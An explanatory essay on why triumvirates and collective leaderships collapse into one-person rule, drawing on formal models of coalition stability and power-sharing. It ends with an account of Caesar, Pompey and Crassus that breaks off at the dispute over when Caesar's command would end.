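# How triumvirates and collective leaderships collapse into one-person rule

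## Shared rule and what counts as its collapse

Collective leadership is rule by a small group whose members are formally equal, or whose leader is formally only first among equals. The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, claimed to govern this way for most of its history. So did many Latin American juntas, the councils of commanders who took power together in a coup. A ruling group of three is a triumvirate, whether a law or a private agreement creates it. The word comes from Rome, which had both kinds. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus made a private pact around 60 BC, and in 43 BC a statute, the *lex Titia*, gave Octavian, Antony and Lepidus a joint office.

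Both Roman triumvirates ended with one man in command of the Roman world. The alliance of Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev, which ran the Soviet Union in the 1920s, ended with Stalin in command. Cases like these have given shared rule a reputation as a stage on the way to one-person rule. How far it deserves that reputation depends on what counts as shared rule and what counts as its end.

One-person rule here means that no other member of the ruling group can block or remove the leader. It has little to do with how hard he works or how harshly he governs. A crowd, a foreign army or an assassin may still overthrow or kill him. Gordon Tullock, an American economist who wrote a book on dictatorship, thought that a dictator "lives continuously under the Sword of Damocles" (quoted in Econlib's short biography, *Gordon Tullock*). Leaders usually reach one-person rule through personalisation, the gradual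 shift of control over appointments, armed force and decisions from a ruling group to its leader. Personalisation can stop partway or be reversed.

### Equality on paper

In 1249 three brothers shared the throne of the Seljuk sultanate of Rum, in what is now Turkey. One held the capital, Konya, and the lands to the west, and another held everything from Konya east to Erzurum. The third, Kayqubad, got minor estates, enough to cover his personal expenses. The three were a triumvirate by title, but in practice only two of them ruled.

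In many ruling groups, one member dominates from the first day. His later sole rule is hardly the collapse of a collective leadership, because power was barely shared to begin with. Identifying a collapse therefore requires a test of whether the members were actually equal, and their titles are not enough to show this.

*Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell 2023) offers a good definition of power sharing. A deal between a ruler and a potential challenger qualifies only if they share the spoils of office and the deal shifts power so that the ruler would suffer for breaking it. The paper calls a deal that only shares spoils a pure spoils transfer. Cabinet ministers in a dictatorship may enjoy large salaries, cars, houses and government contracts for their relatives, but these don't protect them if the ruler can dismiss them without suffering for it. Citizens of the oil-rich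 Gulf monarchies are in a similar position, since they receive well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of political organisation.

In this account, either institutions or the challenger himself can make it harder for the ruler to betray him. Institutions do so, for instance, when the challenger controls part of the agenda, which the ruler must then work to take back, or when a third party enforces the bargain. The challenger does so himself when he commands troops or holds a high post in the security services. Meng and her co-authors have in mind one ruler facing one challenger, but the test extends easily to a group of equals if one asks, for each member, what the others would have to do or give up to cut him out. Kayqubad's brothers could apparently have cut him out in exchange for a few estates.

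Where institutions are weak, as they tend to be just after a coup or in a civil war, a promise to share power through them is not very credible, and members have to rely on force to protect their share. But a member with enough soldiers to defend his share also has enough to try to seize the whole. Meng and colleagues call this a double-edged sword because the same weapons make the ruler's promises more believable and the challenger more dangerous. So members may have the most to fear from one another in the groups where they are most nearly equal in practice. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that members cannot bind themselves not to turn on one another later. Each might sincerely prefer to keep sharing power but be unable to prove it to the rest.

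The official list of rulers is a poor guide to who holds power. A ruling coalition is the set of people who together have enough power to govern and to exclude everyone else. It may be smaller than the official group, as in Konya, or include someone outside it, such as a police chief. The coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup within it is both able and willing to expel the rest. Two members of a three-man junta can nearly always outgun the third, but they may not want to.

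### Three endings

Shared rule can end in full collapse, when one member defeats or outlasts the others and nobody left in the group can stop him. Only full collapse turns collective leadership into one-person rule from within. Shared rule can also end in replacement, when people outside the group take over from all of its members, by force or by agreement. Or it can give way to dominance, in which one member appoints, decides and speaks for the rest, but they can still remove him.

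Replacement, in which an outsider takes over from the whole group, is easy to misread if one only counts rulers before and after. Dahomey, now Benin, tried an unusually explicit form of shared rule in 1970. After a contentious presidential election, its three leading politicians, Hubert Maga, Justin Ahomadégbé-Tomêtin and Sourou-Migan Apithy, formed a Presidential Council and agreed to take turns as president, starting with Maga. The first handover went through, but in October 1972 Mathieu Kérékou, an army officer from outside the council, overthrew it, and he led the country until 1991. Replacement can also happen without a coup against the group. In Brazil in 1930, three officers took power as a junta on 24 October and handed it over ten days later to Getúlio Vargas, the leader of that year's revolution.

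*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, sorts the threats to such regimes into internal ones, such as palace coups and the breakdown of the supporting coalition, and external ones, such as mass protest and revolution. That is close to the distinction between collapse and replacement, but it separates threats by whether they come from inside the regime, not by whether they come from inside the ruling group. Kérékou's coup, for example, came from inside the state but outside the council. Whether shared rule destroys itself depends on whether the threat comes from within the ruling group.

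Dominance is harder to identify. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, treats sharing power with the elite as one of the two basic problems of any dictatorship, along with controlling the masses. He distinguishes contested autocracies, where the leader's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, from established autocracies, where they no longer can. The two look much alike from a distance because both have portraits of the leader, unanimous votes and applauding colleagues. Nikita Khrushchev seemed to much of the world to be in full control of the Soviet Union until October 1964, when his colleagues dismissed him.

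Removing a leader proves that his colleagues had the power to do it, but leaving him in place does not prove that they lacked it, because they may have been content or afraid to act first. To tell dominance from full collapse before the leader falls or dies, an observer has to check whether anyone else still commands troops the leader cannot reassign, whether a committee that could dismiss him still meets, and whether he can fill its seats himself. The answer often remains a judgement, and some well-known collapses may only be cases of dominant leaders whose colleagues never tried to remove them.

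### Tullock's shrinking junta

In *Autocracy* (1987), Tullock makes the boldest claim that shared rule tends to destroy itself. He argues that a junta characteristically shrinks to one man because sooner or later a member plots for supremacy, and either succeeds and rules alone or fails and is expelled by the others. After an expulsion, the remaining members face the same situation again.

The argument is attractive because it requires few assumptions. The plotters do not have to be clever, because a failed plot also reduces the number of rulers. Success or failure affects only how quickly the group shrinks. A junta of five can go through at most four such rounds before one man remains.

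Tullock also offered an explanation for the plots. According to the notes on the book in the *Autocracy* entry of Dominic Ricottone's wiki, he saw a governing coalition as people who divide the benefits of office among themselves and exclude everyone else. A rival can always build another coalition by promising the same benefits to fewer people, purging the top and moving everyone else up a rank. An ambitious member also knows that autocrats rarely choose their successors, so waiting loyally is a poor plan. The danger to a ruler therefore comes from people close to him. Econlib reports Tullock's observation that those who overthrow a government in a revolution have mostly been high officials in it.

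But the arithmetic works only if nobody fills the empty seats and the plots keep coming. A junta whose members sit as heads of the army, navy and air force will normally get a new admiral when the old one goes. Plots may also be infrequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a five-man junta sees one plot every five years on average and that every plot fails. It then needs about twenty years to shrink to one man, and by that time age, a lost war or mass protest may well have ended it. Tullock himself doubted that carefully laid plots are common, since too many people have to know about them and even raising the subject with one or two colleagues is dangerous. He made an exception for countries where coups are an ordinary part of life, and gave South America as his example.

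The mechanism also assumes that the surviving members are slow to learn. A member who helps to expel a colleague brings his own expulsion closer, and if he sees this, he may prefer to protect the colleague. Later formal models depend on this foresight, and in some of them the group stops shrinking well before only one member is left.

Ricottone's wiki lists Tullock's cases as the Soviet Union after Lenin's death, after Stalin's death and after Khrushchev's overthrow, together with many South American juntas. These are one reader's notes and may oversimplify what Tullock wrote, but if they are roughly right, the three Soviet cases differ in how far shared rule collapsed. Stalin's rise after Lenin was a full collapse, but Khrushchev's rise after Stalin was not, since his colleagues removed him. Leonid Brezhnev outlasted his partners at the top after 1964 and in 1977 took the post of head of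 state from one of them, Nikolai Podgorny. The usual view, however, is that collective leadership grew stronger in the Brezhnev years, so the most one can safely claim is that he was dominant. On that reading, one of the three Soviet successions supports the claim that councils collapse into one-person rule, and the other two support the weaker claim that one member usually becomes dominant.

The difference between the stronger and weaker claims has mattered for how scholars study dictatorship. Boix and Svolik (2009) observe that writers have long treated tyranny, the unconstrained rule of one person, as the standard type of dictatorship, and they cite Tullock among the more recent authors who model it this way. This simplification is harmless if councils always shrink to one man, but it leaves out most of the politics if many of them stop at a leader whose colleagues can still dismiss him.

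### What famous cases can and cannot show

A longer list of examples would still not establish Tullock's claim, because the triumvirates people remember are largely those that failed. People remember the Roman ones because they ended in civil war and monarchy. Hardly anyone outside Brazil remembers the three-man regency that governed there for a child emperor from 1831 to 1835, and hardly anyone outside Italy remembers the three cardinals who ran the Papal States for some eight months in 1849 and 1850.

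Relying on the cases historians write about can greatly overstate the risk of collapse. Suppose a hundred groups have shared power and twenty of them ended in full collapse. Historians write at length about fifteen of those twenty and about five of the other eighty. Someone who reads all their books will put the risk at three in four, when it is really one in five. Reading more of the same books will not correct the error. Only a count that starts from every group in power over some period, including those historians rarely discuss, can give a rate. Data on dictatorships since 1946 make an approximate count possible.

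Hindsight also distorts which cases look like shared rule. Once a man rules alone, historians may describe his early companions as equals whom he overcame, even if they were closer to Kayqubad. Conversely, partners in a coup who settle their quarrel within a week may be remembered as one man and his helpers, with no record that they ever shared power.

Case histories can show the order of events in a collapse and the point at which it might have gone differently. The years in which a group held together are as useful for this as the year in which it broke. Cases as different as Rome in 43 BC and Buenos Aires in 1976 can be compared only by asking the same questions of both. Four questions are enough: what each member's power rested on, what upset the balance between them, who outside the group decided the contest, and what happened to the losers.

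Asking what each member's power rested on tests again whether they were actually equal. Legions loyal to their general, a party office that controls appointments and a famous name are all sources of power, but they differ in how easily a colleague can take them away and in whether they grow with use. Asking what upset the balance means looking beyond one member's ambition, since all of them were usually ambitious, often for years before anything happened. Something else must explain the timing, such as a death, a defeat or an office that turned out to matter more than anyone had thought.

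The supporters outside a ruling group deserve more attention than they usually get, because its members seldom fight one another in person. Each member's power comes from the obedience of supporters such as soldiers, officials or party delegates, and the contest ends when enough of them have chosen a side. According to Ricottone's summary, Tullock saw no benefit in belonging to a losing coalition, whether by joining it or by staying too long. Supporters therefore have to guess what other supporters will do, and a small early advantage can turn into a rout.

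How the losers are treated is evidence of how much power the winner has. A leader who can have former colleagues shot is probably beyond their control, while one who has to pension them off may still be constrained by them. The treatment they expect also affects how hard they fight. Tullock remarked that a dictator can always make his chief of staff ambassador to Australia, and a general who expects such a post will presumably fight less desperately to keep his place than one who expects prison.

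## Models of why a ruling group holds or shrinks

Tullock's account of a shrinking junta assumes that members never consider what will happen after the next expulsion. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, working paper 2006, journal version 2008) models members who do. In this model, a pair of rulers nearly always ends as one, but three can hold together because each fears what would follow a plot. Later theorists have often started from this result and relaxed one of its assumptions, and often the three no longer hold together.

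### Why the weaker plotter refuses

In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and everyone knows how much. One can think of it as the number of soldiers who would obey him. Any subgroup with more power than the rest combined can expel them, and the attempt never fails. The survivors may then do the same. Once nobody is both able and willing to expel anyone, the remaining members divide the spoils of office in proportion to their power.

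A ruler who promises to spare a partner later may keep the promise, but cannot make it binding. Boix and Svolik explain that an independent authority strong enough to enforce a bargain among rulers would itself check the power they are trying to keep to themselves, so they have nobody to appeal to.

If a group has two members with powers of 3 and 4, the stronger expels the weaker and keeps everything. The weaker member can see this coming but can't prevent it. A pair is safe only if the two are exactly equal in power, which hardly ever happens.

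When a third member, Five, joins Three and Four, no member alone can expel the other two, because even Five would face a combined power of 7. But any two can expel the third. If Four proposed expelling Five, he and Three would win by 7 to 5, and Three's share of the spoils would rise from 3/12 to 3/7. But Four would then expel Three, so Three would refuse. Three and Four would each refuse to plot with Five for the same reason. Every plot needs a weaker partner, who knows he would be expelled next, so the three stay together even if they detest one another.

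*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016), a review of this research, notes two features of the result. The group can hold together without institutions or a dominant leader, and it can be larger than the smallest group that could win. Any two of Three, Four and Five could govern without the third, but they keep him because he protects the weaker of the two from the stronger.

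### When the strongest member goes first

Adding a fourth member with a power of 10 makes the group unstable. He is stronger than any two of the others combined, so he would take over any group of three that included him. But the members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 together outweigh him by 12 to 10, and they expel him because they know they will be safe with one another once he has gone. Acemoglu and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the Politburo after Stalin's death.

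The strongest member is still removed if his power is only 7.5, but for a different reason. Three and Five together have a power of 8, so they could rule with him without being overrun. But Three would get only 3/15.5 of the spoils in that group, or about 19 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in a group with Four and Five. Four and Five also do better without the strongest member, and the three of them have the power to remove him.

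The former strongman would have been better off with a power of 4.5 instead of 7.5. As a partner, he would then take a smaller share of the spoils than Five would, so the best safe group for Three and Four would include him and exclude Five. He would get 4.5/11.5 of the spoils, about 39 per cent, instead of nothing.

A strong member might want to disband some of his troops if the others could see him do it and he could not call them back. In an extension of the model by Fan (2019), members can destroy some of their own power to make themselves credible as allies. In the original model, the strongest member cannot keep his troops and offer to take a smaller share, because power alone determines how the spoils are split. A real strongman would surely try this, but the offer might not be worth much, because his partners would have to guess how long he would go on taking less than he could seize.

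### Why three and seven hold but five does not

If all members are nearly equal in power, the stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each one more than double the last. A group shrinks when some of its members are strong enough to expel the rest and would be safe from one another afterwards. In a group of four or five, three members form a majority and know that a group of three is stable, so they expel the rest. In a group of six, one set of three will normally be slightly stronger than the other and can do the same. In a group of seven, three members are too few to win, and four, five or six could win but would not be safe from one another afterwards, so the seven stay together. A group of eight to fourteen shrinks to seven, because some set of seven is strong enough to expel the rest and would then be stable. At fifteen, seven members are again too few to win, so the group holds.

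Several survivors can therefore lose their places after a single death. If one of seven near-equals dies, the remaining six are unstable, and three of them expel the other three. If one of three dies, the stronger survivor takes over. Admitting a new member is just as dangerous. Suppose that Three, Four and Five admit a colleague with a power of 2. The newcomer, Three and Four have a combined power of 9 and would be safe as a group of three, so they throw out Five, the strongest member.

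The sequence 1, 3, 7, 15 depends on members having nearly equal power. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example of a stable group of four, with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The strongest member cannot beat the other three, who have 21 between them. But he would dominate any group of three he belonged to, and if the others expelled him, the member with 11 would expel the remaining two. Any change would therefore lead to another that harms someone whose support was needed for the first, so that person would refuse to join.

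The voting rule also matters, and a higher threshold for expulsion can make a trio less stable. Suppose a subgroup needs more than two-thirds of the power to expel anyone, perhaps because defenders have an advantage. Five could not then expel Four if only the two of them remained, because he would hold only 5/9 of their joint power. Four therefore no longer has a reason to protect Three. Four and Five hold 9 of the trio's 12 units, so they can expel Three and remain as a stable pair.

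Acemoglu and colleagues infer from their simple-majority case that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. They may well be, but that would be weak evidence for the model, because many countries have an army, a navy and an air force. A coup by all three will tend to produce a three-person junta whether or not its members have thought about who would be expelled next.

All of this depends on the weaker plotter caring about what happens later. Suppose he shares rule with his partner for one year before the partner turns on him. Three can stay in the trio and take 25 per cent of the spoils every year, or join Four against Five and take 43 per cent for one year and then nothing. He joins if he values next year's spoils at less than about 42 per cent of this year's. Four then expels him and rules alone. Tullock's prediction holds among people who value the future this little,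 who might include the old, the sick and generals who expect to be arrested soon.

### When the stronger side can lose

In the original model the stronger side always wins, which is unrealistic. Polborn and Polborn replaced this assumption with a formula for the probability of winning. If the attackers have combined power *a* and the defenders *d*, the attackers win with probability *a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α), where α measures how strongly the outcome depends on relative power. At α = 1, a side with twice the power wins two times in three, and at α = 2 it wins four times in five. At very high values of α it nearly always wins, which is close to the original model.

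Pairs are still unstable at every value of α except 1, where both members are indifferent between war and peace. Above 1, the stronger member's chance of winning everything is greater than his peacetime share, so he attacks. Below 1, luck matters so much that the weaker member gains by gambling on a fight. Any fight among three therefore eventually leads to one ruler.

A weaker plotter may now join in even though he knows his partner will turn on him, because he might win that fight too. The table applies the formula to Three, Four and Five. A plotter should agree if his chance of becoming sole ruler is higher than his share of the spoils in peace.

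| Plotting pair | Weaker partner's share in peace | His chance of sole rule if α = 2 | His chance of sole rule if α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three and Four | 25% | 24% | 16% |
| Three and Five | 25% | 21% | 7% |
| Four and Five | 33% | 35% | 25% |

At α = 2, Four agrees to join Five against Three, and together they have a 90 per cent chance of winning. Four would then have only a 39 per cent chance of beating Five, but his chance of winning both contests is about 35 per cent, slightly more than the third he already has. So the trio, which was stable when the stronger side always won, breaks up when luck plays a part.

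At α = 5 nobody agrees to a plot in advance, but Four can still attack Five without asking Three. Three would much prefer peace. Once the war has started, though, he has a 16 per cent chance of ending up in sole command if he joins Four, 10 per cent if he stays out and 7 per cent if he joins Five. He therefore joins Four, who began with a third of the spoils and now has a 68 per cent chance of taking all of them. In Polborn and Polborn's model, the middle member can sometimes force the weakest into a war in this way when α is high, and is then the most likely final winner.

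For most values of α, the model has no stable division of power among three members. A division can be stable only if all three differ substantially in power and superior strength counts for neither too much nor too little. This is close to the opposite of the idea that equals keep one another in check, because the nearer the three are to equality, the easier it is to form a plot from which both plotters gain.

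Their test of stability may even count too many groups as stable. It assumes that a member deciding whether to attack compares war with lasting peace, as though nobody else would start a fight if he held back. Someone who fears that his colleagues are about to attack has less peace to lose, and so more reason to attack first. On the other hand, the model doesn't let members buy one another off, as real rulers do all the time with money, provinces and ministries. It's hard to say which omission matters more.

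### Three men with pistols

An older puzzle about three rivals suggests that the weakest may be the most likely to survive. Three men of unequal skill take turns shooting at one another until one is left. The economist Martin Shubik named the game a truel, after "duel". *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* traces the puzzle back to collections from the 1930s and gives one common version, in which the three hit their targets with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

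Suppose the worst shot fires first, then the middle one, then the perfect shot, who never misses. The worst shot should fire into the air, because if he hit either opponent, the other would shoot at him next. The middle man then fires at the perfect shot, who would otherwise kill him. If he misses, the perfect shot kills him. Either way, one of the two better shots is dead and the worst shot fires next. The worst shot survives about 54 per cent of the time, the middle man 36 per cent and the perfect shot 10 per cent.

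In many versions of the truel, a duel among three players, the two strongest fire at each other, and the weakest is the most likely to survive unless the players' skills are very far apart. This result fits stories of dull politicians who outlive brilliant colleagues, but it depends on the rules of the game. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* constructs an equilibrium in which the strongest does best. The two better shots take their turns before the weakest and may both hold their fire. The weakest then has to fire the first shot, because if all three hold fire in succession, the game ends and nobody wins anything.

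A ruling group differs from a truel chiefly because its members can combine their forces. The worst shot in a truel gains by staying out of the fight, but Three does not if the winner of a fight between Four and Five can then crush him. Polborn and Polborn add that three good marksmen may leave one another alone, because whoever kills one opponent exposes himself to the other. In their own model, attacking one rival does not expose the attacker in this way. Real coups probably fall between these two cases, since a man who has just used his best regiments against one colleague may not have them ready for the next.

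### Strength that nobody can measure

Suppose three rulers, Three, Four and Five, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Three refuses to plot with Four against Five because he knows that Four is stronger and could remove him next. If Three mistakenly believes that he could beat Four afterwards, he agrees to the plot. Four also agrees because he expects to beat Three, and the trio breaks up. The risk of such a mistake is small with these powers but large when they are 3.9, 4 and 4.1, because near-equals are most likely to disagree about who is stronger. The fear of being removed next is therefore least reliable at holding a group together when its members are nearly equal.

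Political power is especially easy to misjudge because it depends on what supporters will do in a crisis. A commander may have ten thousand men on his payroll without knowing how many would march against the head of state. This uncertainty makes a fight between members of the ruling group possible, and they may learn the true balance of power only by fighting.

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a leader who uses his position to take power from the allies he governs with, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. This leader can gain power gradually, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model a group either holds or shrinks at once to its final size. According to Gehlbach and colleagues' summary, Svolik's leader succeeds because his allies see his actions imperfectly and he cannot commit himself to stop.

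A leader may gain power through small steps, such as giving a loyal officer a regiment or convening a committee less often. Any of these steps might be ordinary administration, and a coup over a routine appointment would be a dangerous mistake because coups can fail.

An example with invented numbers shows why delay is dangerous. Suppose that the allies lose everything if they rebel and fail, or if they wait and the leader really is seizing power. If a coup has a 60 per cent chance of success, they should rebel once they are more than 40 per cent sure that he is seizing power. If he quietly gains enough support to cut their chance to 30 per cent, they should wait until they are 70 per cent sure. If it falls to 10 per cent, they need to be 90 per cent sure. The stronger he gets, the more proof they need before rebelling, although they would have done better to act earlier on less.

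A leader who passes through this stage has moved from contested to established autocracy. He is much safer once his colleagues can no longer remove him. Svolik argues that this explains why dictators vary so widely in how long they last and how much power they gather. Two leaders who began with the same office and ambitions may end up in very different positions because one leader's allies guessed right about an early appointment and the other's guessed wrong.

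More allies do not necessarily make the threat stronger. They would all benefit from restraining the leader, but those who move first take most of the risk, so each would rather leave it to somebody else. A failed coup may also speed the leader's rise, since it exposes his enemies and gives him a reason to dismiss them.

### Power that members can build

In Svolik's model, the leader gains power that his colleagues lose. Members of a ruling group may also build their own power by recruiting soldiers, raising money or cultivating officials. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan 2025) treats power as something like capital, which takes resources to accumulate and wears away without upkeep. Each additional unit takes at least as many resources as the one before. A person's chance of winning a dispute depends on the difference between his power and everyone else's.

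When rivals are closely matched, a little more power could decide the next dispute, so they all keep building power and none gets ahead. Papazyan calls this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. When one rival is far ahead, neither he nor the others have much reason to build more power, because it would hardly change anyone's chances of winning. This discouragement effect preserves a dictatorship once it exists. An oligarchy combines both effects, because the few at the top are roughly matched and everyone else is too far behind to compete.

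Equality can therefore survive in a small group whose members are free to arm, but only while they all keep up with one another. Papazyan's main finding is that equality always becomes unstable beyond some number of competitors, after which only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies last. He offers this to explain the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that power in any large enough organisation falls into the hands of a few. He doesn't need to assume that the powerful can easily acquire more power, which had seemed important to the explanation in earlier work.

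In Papazyan's model, no particular size protects a larger group from shrinking, unlike in the sequence of 1, 3, 7 and 15. But the model covers whole societies in which families compete over generations, so it is of little use for predicting how long a junta of three will last.

If power can shift, members also have to consider how strong each of them will be in the future. In models of war between states by Fearon (1995) and Powell (2006), which Polborn and Polborn discuss, a strong country attacks because it expects its rival to grow stronger if peace continues. The same logic could apply inside a junta. A general whose colleague has just taken charge of promotions may be safe this year but helpless three years from now. He has a reason to strike now, even if he would have accepted the current balance of power had it been permanent.

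### Rules that members can vote away

All the models so far leave out constitutions, on the assumption that members who can remove one another by force will ignore the rules. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, asks which voting systems would survive if members did obey the rules, including the rules for changing the rules. He was thinking partly of online organisations governed by votes recorded in software, but the question is much the same for a ruling council.

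In Gafni's model, each voter wants the final decision to match their own preference as often as possible. Voters compare the present voting rule with a proposed replacement and vote for the one that suits them better. The present rule determines whether the proposal passes. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if no proposal to replace it can pass.

A group of three that decides by majority vote will keep that rule if members who are indifferent always vote for the status quo. Replacing the rule would require two of the three to gain from the change. Whenever those two agree on a decision, they already win it, and whenever they disagree, only one of them can win, so no new rule can make both better off.

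Majority voting among five is less secure. Suppose that three members, A, B and C, expect always to split two against one, taking turns to dissent, and that D and E always side with the dissenter. The dissenter then wins every vote by three to two, so A, B and C each get their way in only a third of decisions. Without D and E voting, each would get his way in two-thirds. A, B and C hold a majority, so they take away D's and E's votes without breaking any rule, and the five again shrink to three. Gafni shows that a weighted voting system survives whatever its members expect exactly when every minimal winning group has one or two people.

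Even a council of three is unsafe if indifferent members may vote either way. Suppose each member's opinion on any motion is as random as a coin toss. Under majority rule, each gets his way three-quarters of the time. A now proposes that either he or B should be able to approve any motion alone. Both would still get their way three-quarters of the time, so they are indifferent to the change, and if both happen to vote yes, it passes over C's opposition. A can then approve a motion that makes him dictator without anyone else's vote.

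Gafni proves that dictatorship is the only self-maintaining rule in a broad class when members' opinions are modeled as coin tosses and ties may go either way. The class contains every rule under which a unanimous vote decides the matter and additional support never defeats a motion. Barberà and Jackson had earlier found simple majority to be the only stable rule, but they considered only rules that treat all voters alike. Their result no longer holds once members can propose special powers for particular people.

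B's mistake, like that of Tullock's plotters, is failing to look ahead, in his case to what A would do with the new rule. Gafni also considers voters who do look ahead. A rule can then survive because every group that might gain from changing it expects a further change that it would regret. Three refuses to plot with Four for the same reason, although that case involves soldiers instead of votes.

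The usual remedy is to make constitutional changes harder to pass than ordinary decisions, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote. Gafni doubts that this is enough unless the drafters are very careful. Ordinary votes still decide budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and whoever controls those can make the constitution ineffective without amending it.

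## Caesar, Pompey and Crassus, 60 to 49 BC

In the Roman Republic, many people could block political action. Two consuls, the chief magistrates, shared office for a year and could obstruct each other. Any of the ten tribunes, whose job was to protect ordinary citizens, could veto a bill. Popular assemblies passed the laws and elected the magistrates, but politicians usually took their business to the Senate first, where a stubborn speaker could talk until the session ended. Cato the Younger was the most stubborn of these speakers, and by 60 BC he and his friends had frustrated three ambitious men, Caesar, Pompey and Crassus.

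Pompey, Rome's most celebrated general, came home in 62 BC after defeating Mithridates, a king in what is now northern Turkey. He wanted the Senate to ratify the arrangements he had made in the east and to find land for his veterans. Lucullus, whom he had replaced in that war, insisted that the Senate review the arrangements item by item. The Greek historian Appian, writing about two centuries later, reports in *Civil Wars* that Crassus helped Lucullus.

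Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, was patron of the companies that collected taxes in the province of Asia. They had bid far too much for their contracts, and he wanted the state to let them off part of the money. Cato helped to block that too. Caesar had just returned from governing part of Spain and wanted both the consulship and a triumph, the parade of a victorious general. He had to stay outside the city until the parade, but he had to enter it to declare himself a candidate. The Senate had often let men stand in their absence, but Cato blocked Caesar's request by speaking until the session ended, and Caesar gave up the parade. The question of whether he could stand in his absence arose again ten years later, when he had an army.

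### A private bargain

Pompey and Crassus disliked each other and could hardly have made a deal on their own. Caesar, the least powerful of the three, could talk to both. He had supported Pompey for years, and Crassus had guaranteed his debts. He was also about to become consul. Appian says Caesar reconciled them before his election in the summer of 60, but a letter written that December by Cicero, the orator and former consul, suggests that Caesar was still working on it. Caesar also tried to recruit Cicero as a possible fourth member, but Cicero declined.

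The pact between Caesar, Pompey and Crassus had no legal form, since nobody voted on it and it gave them no office. The name "First Triumvirate" is modern, first attested in 1681. The three agreed that nothing should happen in politics that displeased any of them. Each therefore had a veto over the other two, as long as the others respected it.

As consul in 59, Caesar delivered what he had promised. His colleague Bibulus, an ally of Cato, told a crowd that they would not have Caesar's land law that year even if they all wanted it. A mob threw Bibulus off the platform and broke his rods of office, and the assembly passed the law. It also ratified Pompey's eastern arrangements and cut the tax companies' debts by a third. Caesar got a five-year command in northern Italy and Illyricum, on the eastern Adriatic, and the Senate added Transalpine Gaul, now southern France. He expected to be away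 for a long time, and Appian writes that he married his daughter Julia to Pompey because even a friend might come to envy his success.

Bibulus spent much of 59 shut in his house, so Rome seemed to have only one consul. The scholar Varro wrote a book called the *Three-Headed Monster*, which Appian took to be about the coalition. McAlhany (2023), in *One Head Is Worse Than Three*, argues that Varro's target was Caesar alone, as an autocrat who spoke for all three. Only the title of Varro's book survives, so the question can't be settled. If McAlhany is right, one contemporary already thought Caesar was in charge of what later writers described as a partnership. But Caesar's dominance in 59 came mostly from his consulship, which ended with the year.

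### Luca and the three commands

By 56 each man had received what he joined the alliance for, and it was close to collapse. The consuls of 57 and 56 were hostile or indifferent to it. Clodius, a politician backed by street gangs, had been harassing Pompey, who suspected Crassus of encouraging Clodius. Domitius Ahenobarbus, a candidate for the consulship of 55, promised to end Caesar's command.

Caesar, Pompey and Crassus ruled together only intermittently. They could get their way when they all wanted something enough to use force, as in 59 BC, but at other times voters often elected their enemies. Their alliance was therefore a weaker form of shared rule than is commonly thought.

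The threat from Domitius revived the alliance. Caesar met Crassus at Ravenna and Pompey at Luca (now Lucca), both within reach of his province, and about two hundred senators came to pay their respects. The three men agreed that Pompey and Crassus would be consuls together in 55 and then take major provinces. A friendly tribune vetoed elections until the year ended. Caesar's soldiers arrived on winter leave, armed supporters drove other candidates away, and Pompey and Crassus won. A new law gave them Spain and Syria for five years. Pompey took Spain and Crassus took Syria, and they had Caesar's command extended for another five years.

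When Caesar, Pompey and Crassus made their pact, none of them had an army. After 55 all three had one, and their commands were due to end at roughly the same time. The Luca settlement fits Meng and her co-authors' idea of a double-edged sword rather well, since each man was now harder to cheat and more dangerous to quarrel with.

Julia died in childbirth in 54. Pompey turned down a second bride from Caesar's family, yet he lent Caesar a legion the following winter, after the Gauls had destroyed a Roman force. The two men's behaviour doesn't support the view of many ancient writers that Julia's death made a clash unavoidable. Crassus, meanwhile, had invaded the Parthian empire, east of Syria. In June 53 the Parthians caught him near Carrhae, in what is now southern Turkey, and killed him and much of his army.

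### How the junior partner caught up

The conquest of Gaul had by then brought Caesar wealth and prestige. In 60 he had needed Crassus's credit, but by 50, Appian reports, he could pay 1,500 talents for the neutrality of a consul, Aemilius Paulus, and even more for the help of Curio, a tribune who was deep in debt. The Senate had voted fifteen days of thanksgiving for his victories of 57, then a record, and twenty days in 55.

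Caesar also had the army. Appian says that discipline and the profits of war kept his soldiers loyal, and that they knew what he was planning. Appian knew the outcome when he wrote, which may have coloured this last detail. Although the legions did follow Caesar in the end, Morstein-Marx (2021), in the introduction to *Julius Caesar and the Roman People*, cautions against treating the legions of this period as little more than private armies.

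Caesar lacked influence in Rome itself. His candidates had done badly even at the height of his fame, and he had relied on Pompey and Crassus to protect his interests. After Crassus died at Carrhae, he had only Pompey. The models of ruling groups measure each member's power with a single number, but Caesar and Pompey were strong in different places. Caesar could probably win a war, but he did not have the votes in Rome to prevent one.

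Pompey was moving closer to his old enemies. In January 52 a rival's men killed Clodius, whose supporters burned down the Senate house with his body inside it. The Senate turned to Pompey to restore order and made him sole consul, on a motion from Bibulus that Cato supported. Pompey brought in soldiers and used the courts against the worst offenders, as well as several men he objected to only for their bribery. He married Cornelia, the widow of Crassus's son, and her father, Metellus Scipio, soon became his fellow consul. He also took a new term as governor of Spain, which gave him an advantage over Caesar that he had not had under the agreement of 55.

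### When Caesar's command would end

Caesar wanted to be consul again in 48, after the ten-year gap the law required, and to go straight from his command into office. Appian explains that any time between the two would leave him a private citizen at the mercy of his enemies. In 52 all ten tribunes carried a law that let him stand without coming to Rome. Pompey supported it and Cato opposed it. But the law would help Caesar much less if a successor took over his army before the election, due in the summer of 49.

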